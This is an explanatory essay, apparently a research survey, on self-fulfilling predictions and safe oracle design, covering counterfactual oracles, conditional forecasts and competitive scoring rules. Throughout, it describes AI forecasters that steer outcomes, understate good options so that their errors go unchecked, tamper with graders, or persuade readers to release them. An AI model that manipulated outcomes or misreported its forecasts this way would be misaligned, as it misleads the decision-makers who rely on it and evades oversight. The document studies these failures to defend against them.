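In one test, a learner repeatedly predicts two random numbers that average zero, so its best guess for both is zero. But whenever it guesses more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number is no longer random in the next round. The learner can therefore accept a larger error now to make its next prediction easier. Learners that used ordinary gradient descent, which adjusts a model step by step to reduce its current error, kept guessing close to zero.

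The result changed when the researchers added *population-based training* but kept the same definition of error. This method trains many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. A learner that happened to have made its own task easier had a low error when the learners were compared, so the method copied it. Learners trained this way often failed the test, especially in large populations with frequent comparisons.

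The other test was a game the learner played against its own past self. Cooperating lowered its score by half a point in the current round and raised it by a full point in the next. The researchers set the learner to maximize only its current-round score, so it should never have cooperated. Plain learners passed again, and population-based training again produced failures.

Some learners failed without any such selection. In three of five runs, a standard method called Q-learning, which estimates the average reward of each action, kept cooperating 80% to 90% of the time even though it did not plan ahead. The learner mostly repeated its last action, so when it cooperated, it was usually also collecting the point from having cooperated before, and it credited that point to its current action.

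The researchers also simulated a news site where showing an article raises a reader's interest in that topic, and where bored readers leave. With population-based training, the recommender became accurate sooner and changed readers' interests faster and further. The extra change appeared only in recommenders that were more than 60% accurate. Moving learners between copies of the environment, so that none could benefit from its own earlier influence, largely fixed the problem in the two small tests but did not work well on the simulated news site.

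These were tiny models, now six years old, in worlds built to contain the temptation. In *Strangers to Themselves* (September 2026), Blandfort and Pawar trained language models to predict their own behaviour from records of what the models had done. The training improved some narrow predictions but also changed the behaviour being predicted. The study measured self-knowledge, not whether a model would change its behaviour to make its predictions correct. It therefore shows that prediction and behaviour can change together in a language model, but not that either one steers the other.

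### Does an ordinary predictor have any reason to choose?

Many people who build predictors would object that a predictor doesn't choose among futures. They would say that training rewards it for matching data, and that somebody would have to deliberately program it to search for the announcement that is easiest to fulfil.

A language model that learns from a fixed archive of text can't alter the archive. Even when the data do respond to the model, some of Oesterheld and colleagues' procedures hold the outcomes fixed during each adjustment, so they never reward the model for changing those outcomes. Armstrong's first oracle settled at a loss of 16 when a loss of 1 was available at −2, which is not what we would expect from a system that manipulates outcomes to reduce its loss. The plain gradient learners of Krueger and colleagues also passed their tests.

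But a predictor with no motive can still do damage. A procedure that doesn't favour any particular forecast still has to settle on one, and in the bank example any first forecast above 60% leads to a 90% chance of a run. Readers lose their savings in a run whether the newspaper's AI chose that future or reached it from an arbitrary first forecast. The objection answers the worry that a predictor will seek out convenient futures, but not the worry that it will bring about arbitrary ones.

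It also depends on the whole training process, including the parts that people do by hand. A company that tries twenty forecasting models on live users and keeps the one with the lowest error is doing much the same thing as population-based training. Even if each model learned from a fixed archive, with no reward for influence, the company can end up with the one whose forecasts happen to make users more predictable.

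The objection is harder to apply to a planner than to a weather model, because a planner's job is to search through options. If the options are routes scored by travel time, the score doesn't favor a self-fulfilling forecast. If the options include different wordings of the report, and the score includes how accurate the report turns out to be, the planner is in the same position as Armstrong's third oracle. A developer can tell which kind she has built by listing everything the search can vary and checking whether any part of the score is measured after people have read the answer.

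## Does forecasting as if nobody will read the answer solve this?

An oracle passes that check if its developer measures every part of the score while the answer is still secret. The simplest way is to shut the oracle down after each answer, keep the answer from everyone and measure its accuracy later. The oracle then has no influence on the outcome, but nobody can use its answers. In the counterfactual oracle, people read most of the answers, and the score comes only from the few they never see.

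### Random erasure

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, designed it for the worst case. They assumed an oracle of unlimited intelligence and at least one possible answer that would persuade its readers to set it free, which would earn it the highest possible reward. The procedure for each question is as follows:

1. Someone asks for the value of a quantity F, such as a company's profit next year, and the oracle produces an answer, o.
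2. A random device decides, with a small probability, that this is an erasure event, E.
3. If there is no erasure, the oracle gets a reward of zero and the system shuts it down. Only then do people read the answer.
4. If there is an erasure, nobody ever reads the answer. An automated system stores it, waits for the true value of F and grades the answer with a proper scoring rule.

The oracle can no longer gain reward by persuading readers to release it, because its reward is already fixed at zero whenever people read its answer.

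The same procedure gives the oracle a reason to be accurate. Suppose the score is −(F − o)² and erasures happen with probability ε. The expected reward is then

−ε × [Var(F | E) + (E(F | E) − o)²],

where E(F | E) is the average value of F when the answer is erased and Var(F | E) is its variance. The oracle can't change either of them, because on those occasions nobody knows what it answered. It can only shrink the last term, which is zero when o = E(F | E). The best answer is therefore the expected value of F in a world where nobody reads the answer. The random device has to be out of the oracle's reach, since under this rule a reward of zero beats almost any score it could get on an erased occasion.

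### Twenty-six companies

Armstrong and O'Rourke tried this with a small neural network that forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. If nobody sees the forecast, the profits are 25, 24, 23 and so on down to zero. If the forecast is public, investors and customers react, and each company's profit becomes 70% of what it would have been plus 60% of the forecast. For a company that would have earned 6, a public forecast of p leads to a profit of 0.7 × 6 + 0.6p.

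| Public forecast | Profit |
|---|---|
| None | 6 |
| 6 | 7.8 |
| 7.8 | 8.88 |
| 10.5 | 10.5 |

The self-consistent forecast is 10.5, the solution to p = 4.2 + 0.6p. If an oracle learned from public results, its forecast would rise towards 10.5, because each upward correction raises the profit again. The counterfactual oracle learns only from cases where its forecast was erased, so its forecast stays at 6.

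In the experiment, the network's error fell to zero on erased forecasts but not on public ones. The public error remains because, in this set-up, a perfect counterfactual forecast is too low by 30% of the unread profit once it is made public. If people ask about all the companies equally often, the average squared error on public forecasts settles at about 19.

The network's only input was which company the question concerned, so it could not have modelled its readers even if doing so would have improved its score. The experiment confirms what the scoring rewards, but it can't show how a system that understands its readers would learn to reason.

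The idea also works without rewards. Armstrong (2019), in *Oracles, sequence predictors, and self-confirming predictions*, describes a program that predicts the next item in a series of observations. Whenever an erasure happens, a special marker goes into the record. The program always predicts what comes next as if the marker had just appeared. Without the marker, a correct prediction has to remain correct after people read it, so running the program with and without the marker measures how much its answer could change the outcome. For the company above, the two predictions are 6 and 10.5. A large gap indicates that readers' reactions matter, but not whether they would be harmful.

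### Incentive without ability

A *causal influence diagram* maps a decision problem with arrows from causes to effects and special symbols for a system's decisions and rewards. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) proved that a system can benefit from control over something only if a chain of arrows leads from that thing to the system's reward. For an ordinary question-answering system, arrows lead from the answer to the state of the world and from there to the reward, so the system has both a reason to influence the world and a means of doing so.

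The counterfactual oracle never has an arrow from the answer to the world and an arrow from the world to the reward at the same time. If people read the answer, the reward is zero whatever happens, so the world can't affect it. A machine grades the answer only when nobody has read it, and an unread answer has no arrow to the world.

*Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) shows both cases in one diagram, with an actual world where people read the answer and a counterfactual world where they don't. Only the counterfactual world has an arrow to the reward. These diagrams summarize the argument well, but they are reliable only if they include every relevant arrow. An arrow would be missing, for example, if an employee peeked at the stored answers.

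Holtman proposed a version in which real users always get their answers. Like his agents that plan in a deliberately altered model of the world, this oracle uses a model in which people see a blank screen whatever it answers. It finds the answer that best predicts events in that model, then displays it on the real screen.

It is difficult to learn how people behave after a blank screen when no real user has ever seen one. In Armstrong and O'Rourke's design, the system learns this from the erasures, which Holtman describes as a form of exploration, in which a system tries an action to learn its effects. He suggests using earlier occasions when people received an answer to an unrelated question, because that answer told them equally little about the current question. This seems reasonable as long as people react the same way to an irrelevant answer as to a missing one. Their reactions could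 differ, since a manager who asks about next year's profit and gets a blank screen may well telephone an analyst.

### A plan that nobody has read

For a planner, the main limitation is that one can only ask questions whose answers the automated system can grade even when they are erased. Armstrong and O'Rourke give the example of asking whether a medical treatment will work. The answer is useful only if doctors still try the treatment when they can't see the forecast.

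A doctor who sees no forecast gives the patient the usual care, so the system has no result for the new treatment. If the system grades the oracle on whether the patient recovered, the oracle learns to predict recovery under current care, which is the kind of forecast that made asthma look like protection against pneumonia.

The water council's rationing plan shows how much depends on what people do after an erasure. Suppose the council has already written the plan and asks the oracle how likely the taps are to run dry this summer. With the risks used earlier, the oracle's best answer could be any of these:

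| What the council does when it can't see the forecast | Best answer |
|---|---|
| Drops the plan without announcing it | 30% |
| Carries out the plan | 10% |
| Tosses a coin between the two | 20% |

The first answer is the no-plan forecast. The second is a forecast with the plan adopted that leaves out only the effect of the forecast itself. It still includes the hoarding and the hospital's low pressure, because the townspeople hear about the rationing. The third isn't accurate under either policy, and a council that had never decided what to do after an erasure could get a number like it without realizing.

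To get the 10%, the council has to promise to carry out the plan whenever the forecast is erased, even if the forecast would have warned against it. This amounts to experimenting on the town. Hospitals do something similar in randomised trials, with consent and rules for stopping early, but it is riskier for a town with only one reservoir.

The problem is worse if the planner wrote the plan itself, because hiding its answer means hiding the plan, and no person can carry out a plan that nobody has read. A machine could carry it out, giving the grading system a result to grade, but then the answer would affect the world on the same occasions that earn a reward. This restores the missing arrow in the diagram and makes E(F | E) depend on o, so the argument for honesty fails. Having a machine carry out an unread plan also gives the system far more influence than displaying a number on a screen.

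A counterfactual oracle can therefore forecast what happens without a plan, as well as the results of plans that people already have and have promised to try, but it can't learn to write good plans from how those plans turn out.

The first of two partial ways around this is to ask the oracle to predict the plan that somebody else would write. *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* links the design to a proposal by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, in which a system predicts what a human would have told it to do if asked. On erased occasions, the town's engineers would write their own plan, and a program would measure how close the oracle's version came. Grading doesn't require anyone to carry out either plan. The oracle could save the engineers a great deal of time, but training would also reward it for reproducing their mistakes.

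The other is Armstrong and O'Rourke's second design, the *low-bandwidth oracle*, which picks from a short list of answers that people have judged safe. People read its choice and act on it. For example, they could fund the research project the oracle picked and another drawn at random, then reward the oracle according to how much better its choice did. This allows a plan to be scored on its results, but it removes the protection against self-fulfilling answers. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn against questions where naming an unlikely option is enough to make it likely, and a plan that succeeds because an oracle endorsed it would be an example.

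### Is it the wrong world?

A counterfactual oracle forecasts as if nobody will read its answer, and anyone who reads it knows that this premise is false. Heitzig (2026) points out in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory* that people know when they ask that they will read the answer, so if the outcome depends on what they come to believe, the forecast "describes the wrong world". For example, an investor who reads a profit forecast of 6 will see a profit of 7.8. Armstrong's fourth simulated oracle was wrong in the same way.

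If the reader knows how the market reacts, she could try to correct for this by working out that a forecast of 6 leads to a profit of 7.8. The correction works only if she keeps it to herself. If she publishes 7.8, the profit will be 8.88, and repeating the correction would bring her closer to the self-consistent forecast that the design was meant to avoid.

For some questions, though, the oracle should predict the world in which nobody reads its answer. Holtman points out that people who ask about future risks want predictions that will prove false because somebody acted on them. The oracle's forecast of a 30% chance of dry taps is useful if it leads the council to prevent them.

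The unread forecast can also be enough to choose the best option. Armstrong and O'Rourke call a question *top answer preserving* if the best answer stays the same once people know it. Publishing forecasts for all 26 companies raises every profit by 30%, so the most profitable company remains the most profitable. The navigation app's question is not top answer preserving, because the side road stops being faster once everybody follows the forecast.

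The objection is therefore correct for any outcome that readers can influence, and it limits what the answer means. The answer can still be useful if it is labelled on screen as assuming that nobody has seen it. But the label doesn't make it safe to publish. The design removes the oracle's reason to choose a harmful answer, but it doesn't check whether an honest answer would do harm. For example, an accurate forecast that a weak bank will probably fail, made as if nobody would read it, can still frighten the bank's depositors once it is published.

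Two proposals from 2026 assume that people will read the answer. Heitzig's oracle reports a set of probabilities instead of a single probability, and *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) treats the release of a prediction as an intervention whose consequences the predictor can model.

### Asking again, and asking elsewhere

Armstrong and O'Rourke forbid the obvious response to an erased answer, which is to ask again. If people ask a second oracle after the erasure E₁, the first oracle's best answer is still E(F | E₁), but that average now includes the effects of the second oracle's answer. People wanted E(F | E₁, E₂), the expected value with both answers erased.

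In the company example, suppose the managers put every erased question to the same oracle again until they get an answer, p, and publish it. The profit on "erased" occasions is then 4.2 + 0.6p. The oracle's best answer solves p = 4.2 + 0.6p, which again gives 10.5, so the erasures make no difference. If the managers ask again only half the time, the best answer is about 7.3. If they do so a tenth of the time, it is about 6.2, so occasional lapses do limited damage here.

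The forecast of 10.5 is arguably an improvement, since the public forecast now comes true. But when a question has several self-consistent answers, such as the bank run with its 10%, 60% and 90%, repeated asking makes all of them possible again, and the oracle's answer again helps decide which one happens.

A ban on asking again would be hard to enforce. Rubi and Johannes, in *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, expect users to rephrase a question or split it into parts, and an answer to a related question may reveal much of what the erasure was meant to hide. Asking everything at once helps a little, and the original design allows this by putting many questions under a single erasure event and adding their scores together.

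The ban also does not affect oracles that belong to other people. Rubi and Johannes imagine that OpenAI and DeepMind each build a counterfactual oracle and ask it about semiconductor prices. Neither developer breaks any rule, but each oracle predicts a world in which its own answer is secret and the other's is public. If two such oracles forecast the company's profit, their answers p and q satisfy p = 4.2 + 0.6q and q = 4.2 + 0.6p, so both equal 10.5.

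The developers could agree to use the same random device, so that all their answers disappear together. A reader of the post on random training episodes warned that otherwise each oracle would learn from the others' public answers. But the agreement would have to include every developer, including competitors and foreign governments.

Another approach is to have the oracle predict a world without oracles. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) recommends something close to this for predictive models in general. The model should predict a world in which people have committed to ignoring its output if a truly random number comes out a certain way, and in which there are no powerful AI systems. Rubi and Johannes see two difficulties. If the oracle just happens not to exist, people in the imagined world will want one and build it, and its answers will shape that world. If oracles are impossible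 there, the imagined world is so unlike ours that some of its lessons don't carry over. People there might still produce good research on AI safety, but they would have no reason to work out a policy for delaying the release of advanced AI. It is also impossible to train a system on outcomes from a world that never occurs.

In the comments, one reader suggested a smaller change, in which oracles exist but nobody can ever read their predictions. Another replied that people who got no answer would build an oracle that gave one. The first reader clarified that something like a law of nature would have to make the predictions unreadable.

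More practically, Rubi and Johannes suggest replacing the oracle's missing answer with one from a much simpler predictor whose answers are fixed in advance. If the substitute always predicts 5, the oracle forecasts 4.2 + 0.6 × 5 = 7.2. This forecast describes a world close to ours and doesn't depend on any other answer the oracle might give. Somebody has to choose the 5, though, and Rubi and Johannes note that it must not be the oracle.

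### What the training leaves open

The oracle described so far maximises only its reward on the current question. But developers train a network on graded answers rather than giving it that goal directly, and different ways of reasoning can produce the same grades.

Rubi and Johannes therefore separate two properties. An oracle is *counterfactual* if it forecasts a world that its answer doesn't influence. It is *consequence-blind* if it chooses its answers without regard to their effects. A person who is asked whether Harry Potter would beat Superman describes an imaginary world, but may still choose the answer that will impress their friends. An oracle could likewise forecast a world where nobody reads its answer, yet choose that answer for its effect on the real world. Rubi and Johannes conclude that predicting a counterfactual world adds safety only to the extent that it makes the oracle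 consequence-blind.

For example, an oracle might have learned to raise its accuracy over many questions, not just the current one. It would then benefit from giving answers that lead people to ask easier questions later. Under the squared-error rule, the penalty for an answer that is wrong by one percentage point is only 0.01², or 0.0001, when the answer is erased and zero when it is read, so training would discourage such a small distortion only weakly.

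The best reply is Christiano's argument, quoted in the post on random training episodes, that a system can't behave well only on the erased questions if they are chosen at random after it answers. Any question might be erased, so a system that answers well on the erased questions must, on average, answer well on the others too. This is an advantage over training once on old records and hoping that the world doesn't change.

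However, it covers only what the grading measures. Two networks can get identical grades, one by bringing its answer close to the truth and the other by making the grading machine report a small error. They differ only when the second finds a way to tamper with the machine, which the design assumes can't happen. In the comments on that post, the AI safety researcher Alex Turner objected that the grader is a physical system like any other, so the developer is still running something that looks for ways to do damage.

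The same post also suggests that the oracle might predict that a hostile person or system will control its grading by the time the outcome is known. Its best answer would then be whatever that person or system wants to reward. This would require remarkable foresight, but it becomes more plausible the longer the forecast runs.

Rubi and Johannes argue that honest reporting may be simpler to learn than strategic reporting. Every successful policy has to estimate the probabilities, and also working out which report would serve it best takes extra calculation that training doesn't reward. A commenter on their post thought it obvious that oracles would consider only the current question unless trained otherwise. Experiments by Krueger and colleagues support this for plain gradient learners, but not for population-based training.

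Rubi and Johannes agree that this is the more likely outcome, but say that training doesn't push towards it and that they know of no way to guarantee it or test for it. Everitt, Kumar and colleagues assume that a trained system goes on acting as if it were maximising its training reward after the rewards have stopped. That assumption is reasonable for analysing a design before anyone builds it. But whether a particular network behaves that way is an empirical question, and experiments on a network with one hidden layer and 26 possible inputs can't settle it.

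### The cost of an erasure

Whenever the system erases an answer, someone goes without it. If the system erases 1% of answers, the developer needs 100,000 questions to get 1,000 graded ones. Rubi and Johannes call this training expensive and slow, and point out that the oracle learns nothing from the answers people read. Erasing a larger share of answers speeds up the learning but makes the oracle less useful.

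The developer also cannot exempt urgent questions from having their answers hidden. If the system never hides an answer about a failing bank, the oracle gets no training on failing banks, and Christiano's argument no longer applies to them. A bank supervisor therefore has to accept in advance that the forecast may be hidden on the day she most needs it, and that she is not allowed to look for a substitute.

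Long forecasts also require waiting for the outcome. Everitt, Kumar and colleagues give the example of asking how to secure a healthy climate a hundred years from now. One could follow the advice for a century and then grade it, but that is probably too slow for training, and bad advice would do a lot of damage in the meantime. They raise this problem for any system that learns from outcomes. Erasure makes it worse, because only a small share of the outcomes count and people must avoid asking again for the whole period.

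One alternative is *debate*, in which two systems argue for different answers and a person rewards the more convincing one. The reward arrives immediately, but it depends on somebody reading the answers, which allows the kind of influence that erasing them was meant to prevent.

Erasure is most practical for short-term forecasts that people request constantly and can easily check. The navigation company could hide all its forecasts from the drivers in a town on one random morning in a hundred. Across a thousand towns, this would give it about 3,650 mornings a year on which to check hidden forecasts against actual travel times, and each driver would go without a forecast about once every three months. The company would soon have a good estimate of how long the side road takes when nobody sees the forecast. But it would have to send half the drivers down that road to learn how long the trip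 takes when the app does so.

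## Can a planner forecast every option instead of what will happen?

A council short of water can ask for a conditional forecast, which gives the risk of dry taps under each option: 30% if it does nothing, 45% if it only announces rationing, and 10% if it carries the rationing out. This lets the council compare the no-plan and plan-adopted forecasts without anyone having to predict which option it will choose. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change similarly predicts global temperatures under several scenarios for air pollution.

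In *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij show the advantage of forecasting each option with a simplified Covid epidemic. Policymakers impose social distancing if the forecast chance of a large outbreak is above 50%. Distancing always prevents the outbreak, and without distancing it always happens. No single number is correct, because the true chance is zero if the forecast is above 50% and 100% otherwise. But a planner can correctly forecast many cases without distancing and few with it. The policymakers then choose distancing, and there are few cases, as forecast.

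The same change helps the school with the tutoring threshold, where "85% with a tutor, 60% without" is correct.

This works because the forecast could affect the outbreak only through the policymakers' decision, so once that decision is taken as given, the forecast can't change the outcome. Similarly, Fybish and Susnjak describe hospital models that predict which patients will soon be readmitted. A high-risk forecast prompts extra care after discharge, which may keep the patient from returning. A forecast of the risk both with and without that care would stay correct whether or not the patient received it.

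Researchers who forecast Covid cases in Germany and Poland avoided the problem differently, by looking only a short time ahead, before any new public health measures could have much effect. That works for an epidemic forecast, but it doesn't help a planner that has to compare the effects of measures.

### When the forecast has another way to act

Boeken and colleagues show in their main theorem when conditional forecasts solve the problem. Given a graph with arrows from causes to effects, a correct conditional forecast exists in every world that fits the graph if and only if the action blocks every path from the forecast to the outcome.

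If the forecast can affect the outcome only through the action, the chance of the outcome under each action is the same whatever the planner forecasts, so the planner can report that chance. If the forecast can also affect the outcome in another way, one can construct a world where every forecast is wrong, because the outcome's distribution always differs from all those the planner forecast for the actions.

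Suppose the town's newspaper prints the planner's forecasts. If the printed risk without rationing is above 20%, households save water, which cuts the risk to 15%. If the printed risk is 20% or less, they don't, and the risk stays at 30%. Any number printed for "no rationing" will therefore be wrong, even though the forecast already assumes what the council does.

A correct forecast can still be possible when there is a bypass, since the theorem is about every world that fits the graph. But a bypass can bring back the other problems of a single forecast. Suppose a supervisor keeps a weak bank open, and depositors who see a leaked forecast react as the newspaper's readers did. Then 10%, 60% or 90% could each be a correct forecast for "if you keep the bank open". If the forecast starts a panic whatever the supervisor does, listing her options doesn't prevent it.

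One remedy is to show the forecast only to the person who decides. Another is to add to the condition, as the theorem allows, so that a line reads "if there is no rationing and households save water". The longer condition makes the forecast correct again but less useful as advice, because the council can't choose what households do.

Options can also be too vague. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) gives the example of a professor who asks for a forecast of how much he will enjoy lunch at each nearby restaurant. If the forecast for one restaurant is poor, he may go there anyway, order something cheap, and not enjoy it. The forecast has then influenced his lunch through his choice of dish, which the list of options left out. The rationing plan has many such choices, including which district loses pressure first.

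The theorem also requires that no hidden factor influences both the action and the outcome. Otherwise, the council's choice would be a clue about the reservoir.

### The forecast nobody tests

A developer can grade only the forecast for the option taken, so the planner may have a reason to report an incorrect forecast even when every option has a correct one.

Suppose option A succeeds 60% of the time and option B 10%, and the decision-maker picks whichever has the higher forecast. The developer uses squared error, so the penalty is (f − y)², where f is the forecast for the chosen option and y is 1 for success and 0 for failure. If the true chance of success is p, the expected penalty is again the variance of the outcome plus the square of the forecaster's own error:

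p(1 − p) + (f − p)².

The forecaster can lower the first term, the option's unpredictability, only by getting the decision-maker to choose something else.

| Forecast for A | Forecast for B | Option chosen | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% (honest) | 10% (honest) | A | 0.24 |
| 5% | 10% (honest) | B | 0.09 |
| 60% (honest) | 65% | B | 0.39 |

Forecasting a 5% chance of success for A cuts the penalty from 0.24 to 0.09. The decision-maker then chooses B, which nearly always fails, and nobody discovers that the forecast for A was false because nobody tries A. Exaggerating B's chances doesn't help the forecaster, because the developer sees how B turns out. A forecaster trained on this penalty would therefore learn to understate the chances of good options while staying accurate about the options people take, and its track record would look excellent.

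In an example from Boeken and colleagues, jams on one road are hard to predict, so a forecaster can announce a terrible jam there and send everyone down a more predictable road. Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Decision Scoring Rules*, describe a starker case, in which the best action has several equally likely outcomes and another action is certain to end badly. With four possible outcomes, an honest forecast for the best action earns 0.25 under the quadratic rule, while an honest forecast for the bad action earns 1, the highest possible score.

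Forecasters can be tempted by more than predictability. In 1999 the economist Robin Hanson proposed *decision markets*, in which experts take turns revising a public forecast for each option. The market pays each expert for improving on the previous forecast and cancels the payments for options that nobody takes. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) shows how this can go wrong, using the example of a company choosing between solar and wind energy. The current forecast is a 2/3 chance of profit for solar and 2/5 for wind. The last expert agrees about wind but knows that solar's chance is only 1/3.

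If the expert only corrects the market's forecast for solar, the company invests in wind, and she earns nothing because she hasn't corrected the forecast for wind. If she also falsely claims that wind has no chance of making a profit, the company invests in solar, and she earns an expected 2/9. The company ends up with the worse investment because the expert knew something about solar that the market didn't.

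### Why a better formula doesn't help

The computer scientists Othman and Sandholm described this kind of misreporting in 2010. They considered a single forecaster advising a decision-maker who always takes the option with the best forecast. They proved that no symmetric scoring rule can guarantee that the decision-maker both takes the best option and gets an honest forecast for it.

A symmetric scoring rule treats all outcomes alike, so the forecaster expects the same score from a near-certain failure as from a near-certain success, and a higher score from either than from a 60% chance of success. A rule that favours success avoids this, but someone must first specify what counts as success.

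Boeken and colleagues extend the result to people who decide in other ways. In one example, the decision-maker chooses A unless the forecast for A is 40% or lower and the forecast for B is 40% or higher. With the success rates used above, a forecaster that reports 40% for both options gets B chosen, at an expected penalty of 0.18. That is lower than the 0.24 for honest forecasts, even though the forecast for B is four times B's true success rate. The false report also has the lower expected penalty if the decision-maker picks at random a third of the time, at about 0.20 compared with 0.22 for honest forecasts.

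### Sometimes choosing at random

Random choice does work if the grading corrects for it. Chen and colleagues give every option some chance of selection and divide the score by that chance. Suppose the decision-maker takes A with probability 95% and B with probability 5%. The expected penalty is

0.95 × (penalty for A ÷ 0.95) + 0.05 × (penalty for B ÷ 0.05),

which is the penalty for A plus the penalty for B, as if somebody had tried both. Honest forecasts cost 0.33. Calling A 5% raises the cost to 0.63, and the forecaster can't reduce it by making B the likelier choice.

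Chen and colleagues compare this to a teaching assistant who has time to mark only one question on each exam. If some questions are more likely to be marked, students will neglect the others. The assistant can prevent this by giving every question some chance of being marked and making the less likely ones worth more.

The drawback is that the decision-maker must sometimes take an option she knows is bad. Chen and colleagues prove that a decision market always requires this, and that a single expert almost always does. If one of the council's plans cuts off the hospital completely, the council must occasionally carry out that plan. It can make the chance very small, but the score for a plan chosen one time in a thousand is then weighted a thousandfold, so the developer needs a huge number of graded decisions before the scores are informative. Hudson also doubts that people can commit to a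 terrible option, or that they know the exact probability that they would take each one.

These objections matter less in a simulation, where a bad choice hurts nobody. *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems* (Wang and Pfeiffer, 2022) used scoring rules of this type to train simulated agents that each held part of the information needed for a decision.

### Paying by results

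A company can also give its adviser a share of the profits. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that, apart from unusual cases, every sound way of paying one expert for a recommendation and a forecast amounts to giving or selling the expert shares in the project.

Suppose a share pays 1 if the chosen option succeeds, and the forecaster can buy up to one share in small pieces, at a price that rises steadily from 0 to 1. It buys until the price equals the chance of success it expects, so if it buys 0.6 of a share when A is chosen, we can infer that it gives A a 60% chance. Its expected profit is half the square of that chance, or 0.18 for A. For B, which it gives a 10% chance, the expected profit is only 0.005, so it recommends A.

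This arrangement needs no random choices, but Oesterheld and Conitzer show that it can give the forecaster a positive reason to be honest only about which option is best and how valuable its result will be on average. The council would have to combine dry taps and hospital pressure into one number, and the forecaster would have no reason to get the hospital's 6% right as long as the total was right. An extra reward for accuracy about the hospital would bring back the preference for predictable plans.

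Boeken and colleagues found a partial solution to this problem. If the council knows that the expected values of any two options differ by more than some amount, it can add a reward for accuracy no larger than that amount. The reward is then too small to change the recommendation but still rewards honesty about the chosen option. They suggest that such a gap may exist for bold choices, such as a risky operation. The gap is much harder to assume when a planner compares a hundred similar rationing schedules.

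Paying by results also gives the forecaster a stake in what happens, which the designers of oracles wanted to avoid. The payment depends on somebody's measurement of the result, and Hudson warns that the method can fail if the outcome changes what the decision-maker wants or whether she can report it honestly. Oesterheld and Conitzer add that when several experts hold shares, none should be able to bet against the project, or an expert could profit from its failure.

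### Making forecasters compete

The 2010 impossibility result applies to a single forecaster. Hudson avoids it by grading two or more against each other. With two, each forecaster's score is its rival's penalty minus its own. If both are honest, both score zero whichever option the decision-maker picks. Option B is still easier to predict, but that lowers both penalties equally, so neither forecaster benefits.

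In the simplest version, the decision-maker is also *optimistic*, meaning she believes the most favourable forecast for each option. Suppose both forecasters give A a 5% chance. She picks B, and both score zero. But if one changes its forecast for A to an honest 60%, she picks A, and the honest forecaster wins by 0.55², or about 0.30. If one forecaster instead exaggerates its forecast for B to 80%, she picks B, and a rival that honestly forecast 10% wins by 0.49.

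Hudson proves that whenever neither forecaster can gain by changing only its own report, the decision-maker picks the best option and both forecasts for it are honest. This also holds when a decision-maker with ordinary preferences averages the two forecasts. Another theorem shows that any symmetric rule with this guarantee must be *zero-sum*, meaning that one forecaster's gain is always another's loss. Hudson concludes that developers are very unlikely to create these incentives by accident.

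The guarantee is weaker for options the decision-maker rejects. The forecasters have no reason to lie about these options, but they are punished only for large errors, which a rival could exploit by making a rejected option look attractive enough to try. A decision-maker who wants honest forecasts for more options can choose at random among those she is willing to take. She can leave out catastrophic options, which the method of Chen and colleagues does not allow.

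A long list of detailed options prevents the professor's problem at lunch, and it is also manageable. The decision-maker can ask the forecasters to compare one half of the list with the other, keep the better half and repeat, so choosing among 1,024 rationing schedules takes ten comparisons. Hudson shows that one comparison is enough if a separate forecaster first predicts which schedule she will choose.

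Hudson tested the idea in a small artificial world with eight actions and eight outcomes. A simulated decision-maker usually took the action with the best forecast, and Hudson deliberately rewarded the models during training for influencing that choice. When the models didn't compete, they became very accurate about the actions taken, but their accuracy across all actions rose at first and then fell sharply, and the decision-maker's results stopped improving. When the models competed, accuracy and results both kept rising.

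In a second experiment, Hudson started with models that had already learned to manipulate the choice. Competition between two different forecasts from the same model removed this behaviour faster and more completely than taking away the reward for manipulation. Hudson suspects that the decision-maker tried a wider range of actions during that training. Competition between a model's forecast and an identical copy of it had about the same effect as taking away the reward. Nobody has yet shown that this works with real data.

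The proofs assume that all the forecasters know the true probabilities, and a company can make a bad choice when one of them doesn't. In the solar example, suppose one forecaster sincerely gives solar a 2/3 chance, a better-informed one gives it the correct 1/3, and both give wind 2/5. An optimistic company believes the 2/3 and invests in solar. The better-informed forecaster wins the contest, and training would correct the other over many rounds, but this company has already made the wrong investment. Hudson considers the assumption less of a worry when both forecasts come from the same model, but that is also when they are most likely to share a mistake.

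A simpler way to use two forecasters is to have one recommend an option and the other forecast its outcome. The first is rewarded according to the result, and the second for accuracy. Each has a reason to be honest even if they know different things. But somebody still has to put a value on the result, whereas in Hudson's method the decision-maker only has to say which forecast she prefers. That choice can also be hard, because a full forecast of what a rationing plan will do to a town is a long document. A person may find it easier to judge how one summer went than to compare several such forecasts without being misled by the one that reads best.

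### Grading only the error

Boeken and colleagues keep the single forecaster and change what the penalty measures. Honest forecasts for A and B receive different expected penalties only because of the unpredictability term, p(1 − p). If the developer subtracts this term, the expected penalty is (f − p)². That is zero for an honest forecast of either option, so the forecaster gains nothing by steering people towards B.

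The developer doesn't know p, but she can estimate the penalty if people take the same option several times after the same forecast. If they take it n times and a share s of the attempts succeed, her estimate is

(f − s)² − s(1 − s) ÷ (n − 1).

For example, if the forecast was 60% and seven of ten attempts succeeded, the estimate is 0.010 − 0.023 = −0.013. A single estimate can be negative, but on average the estimates equal the true squared error. This holds with as few as two attempts, although individual estimates are then very noisy.

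The method also works when the forecast influences the outcome by some route other than the action, as long as a correct forecast exists. But although it removes the forecaster's reason to lie, it gives no reason to be honest about options that nobody takes. A forecaster that gives 60% for A and 10% for B has an expected penalty of zero, and so does one that gives 5% for A and 10% for B. To tell them apart, the decision-maker has to try A sometimes.

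Training is also easier if every option has some chance of being chosen and the forecast affects the outcome only through the action. Boeken and colleagues prove that a single round of retraining then produces a model that is correct, stable and optimal, provided that training scores the model only on its error and the model is flexible enough to fit the truth. This removes the gap between stable and optimal forecasts that led the bank's model to exaggerate the risk of default.

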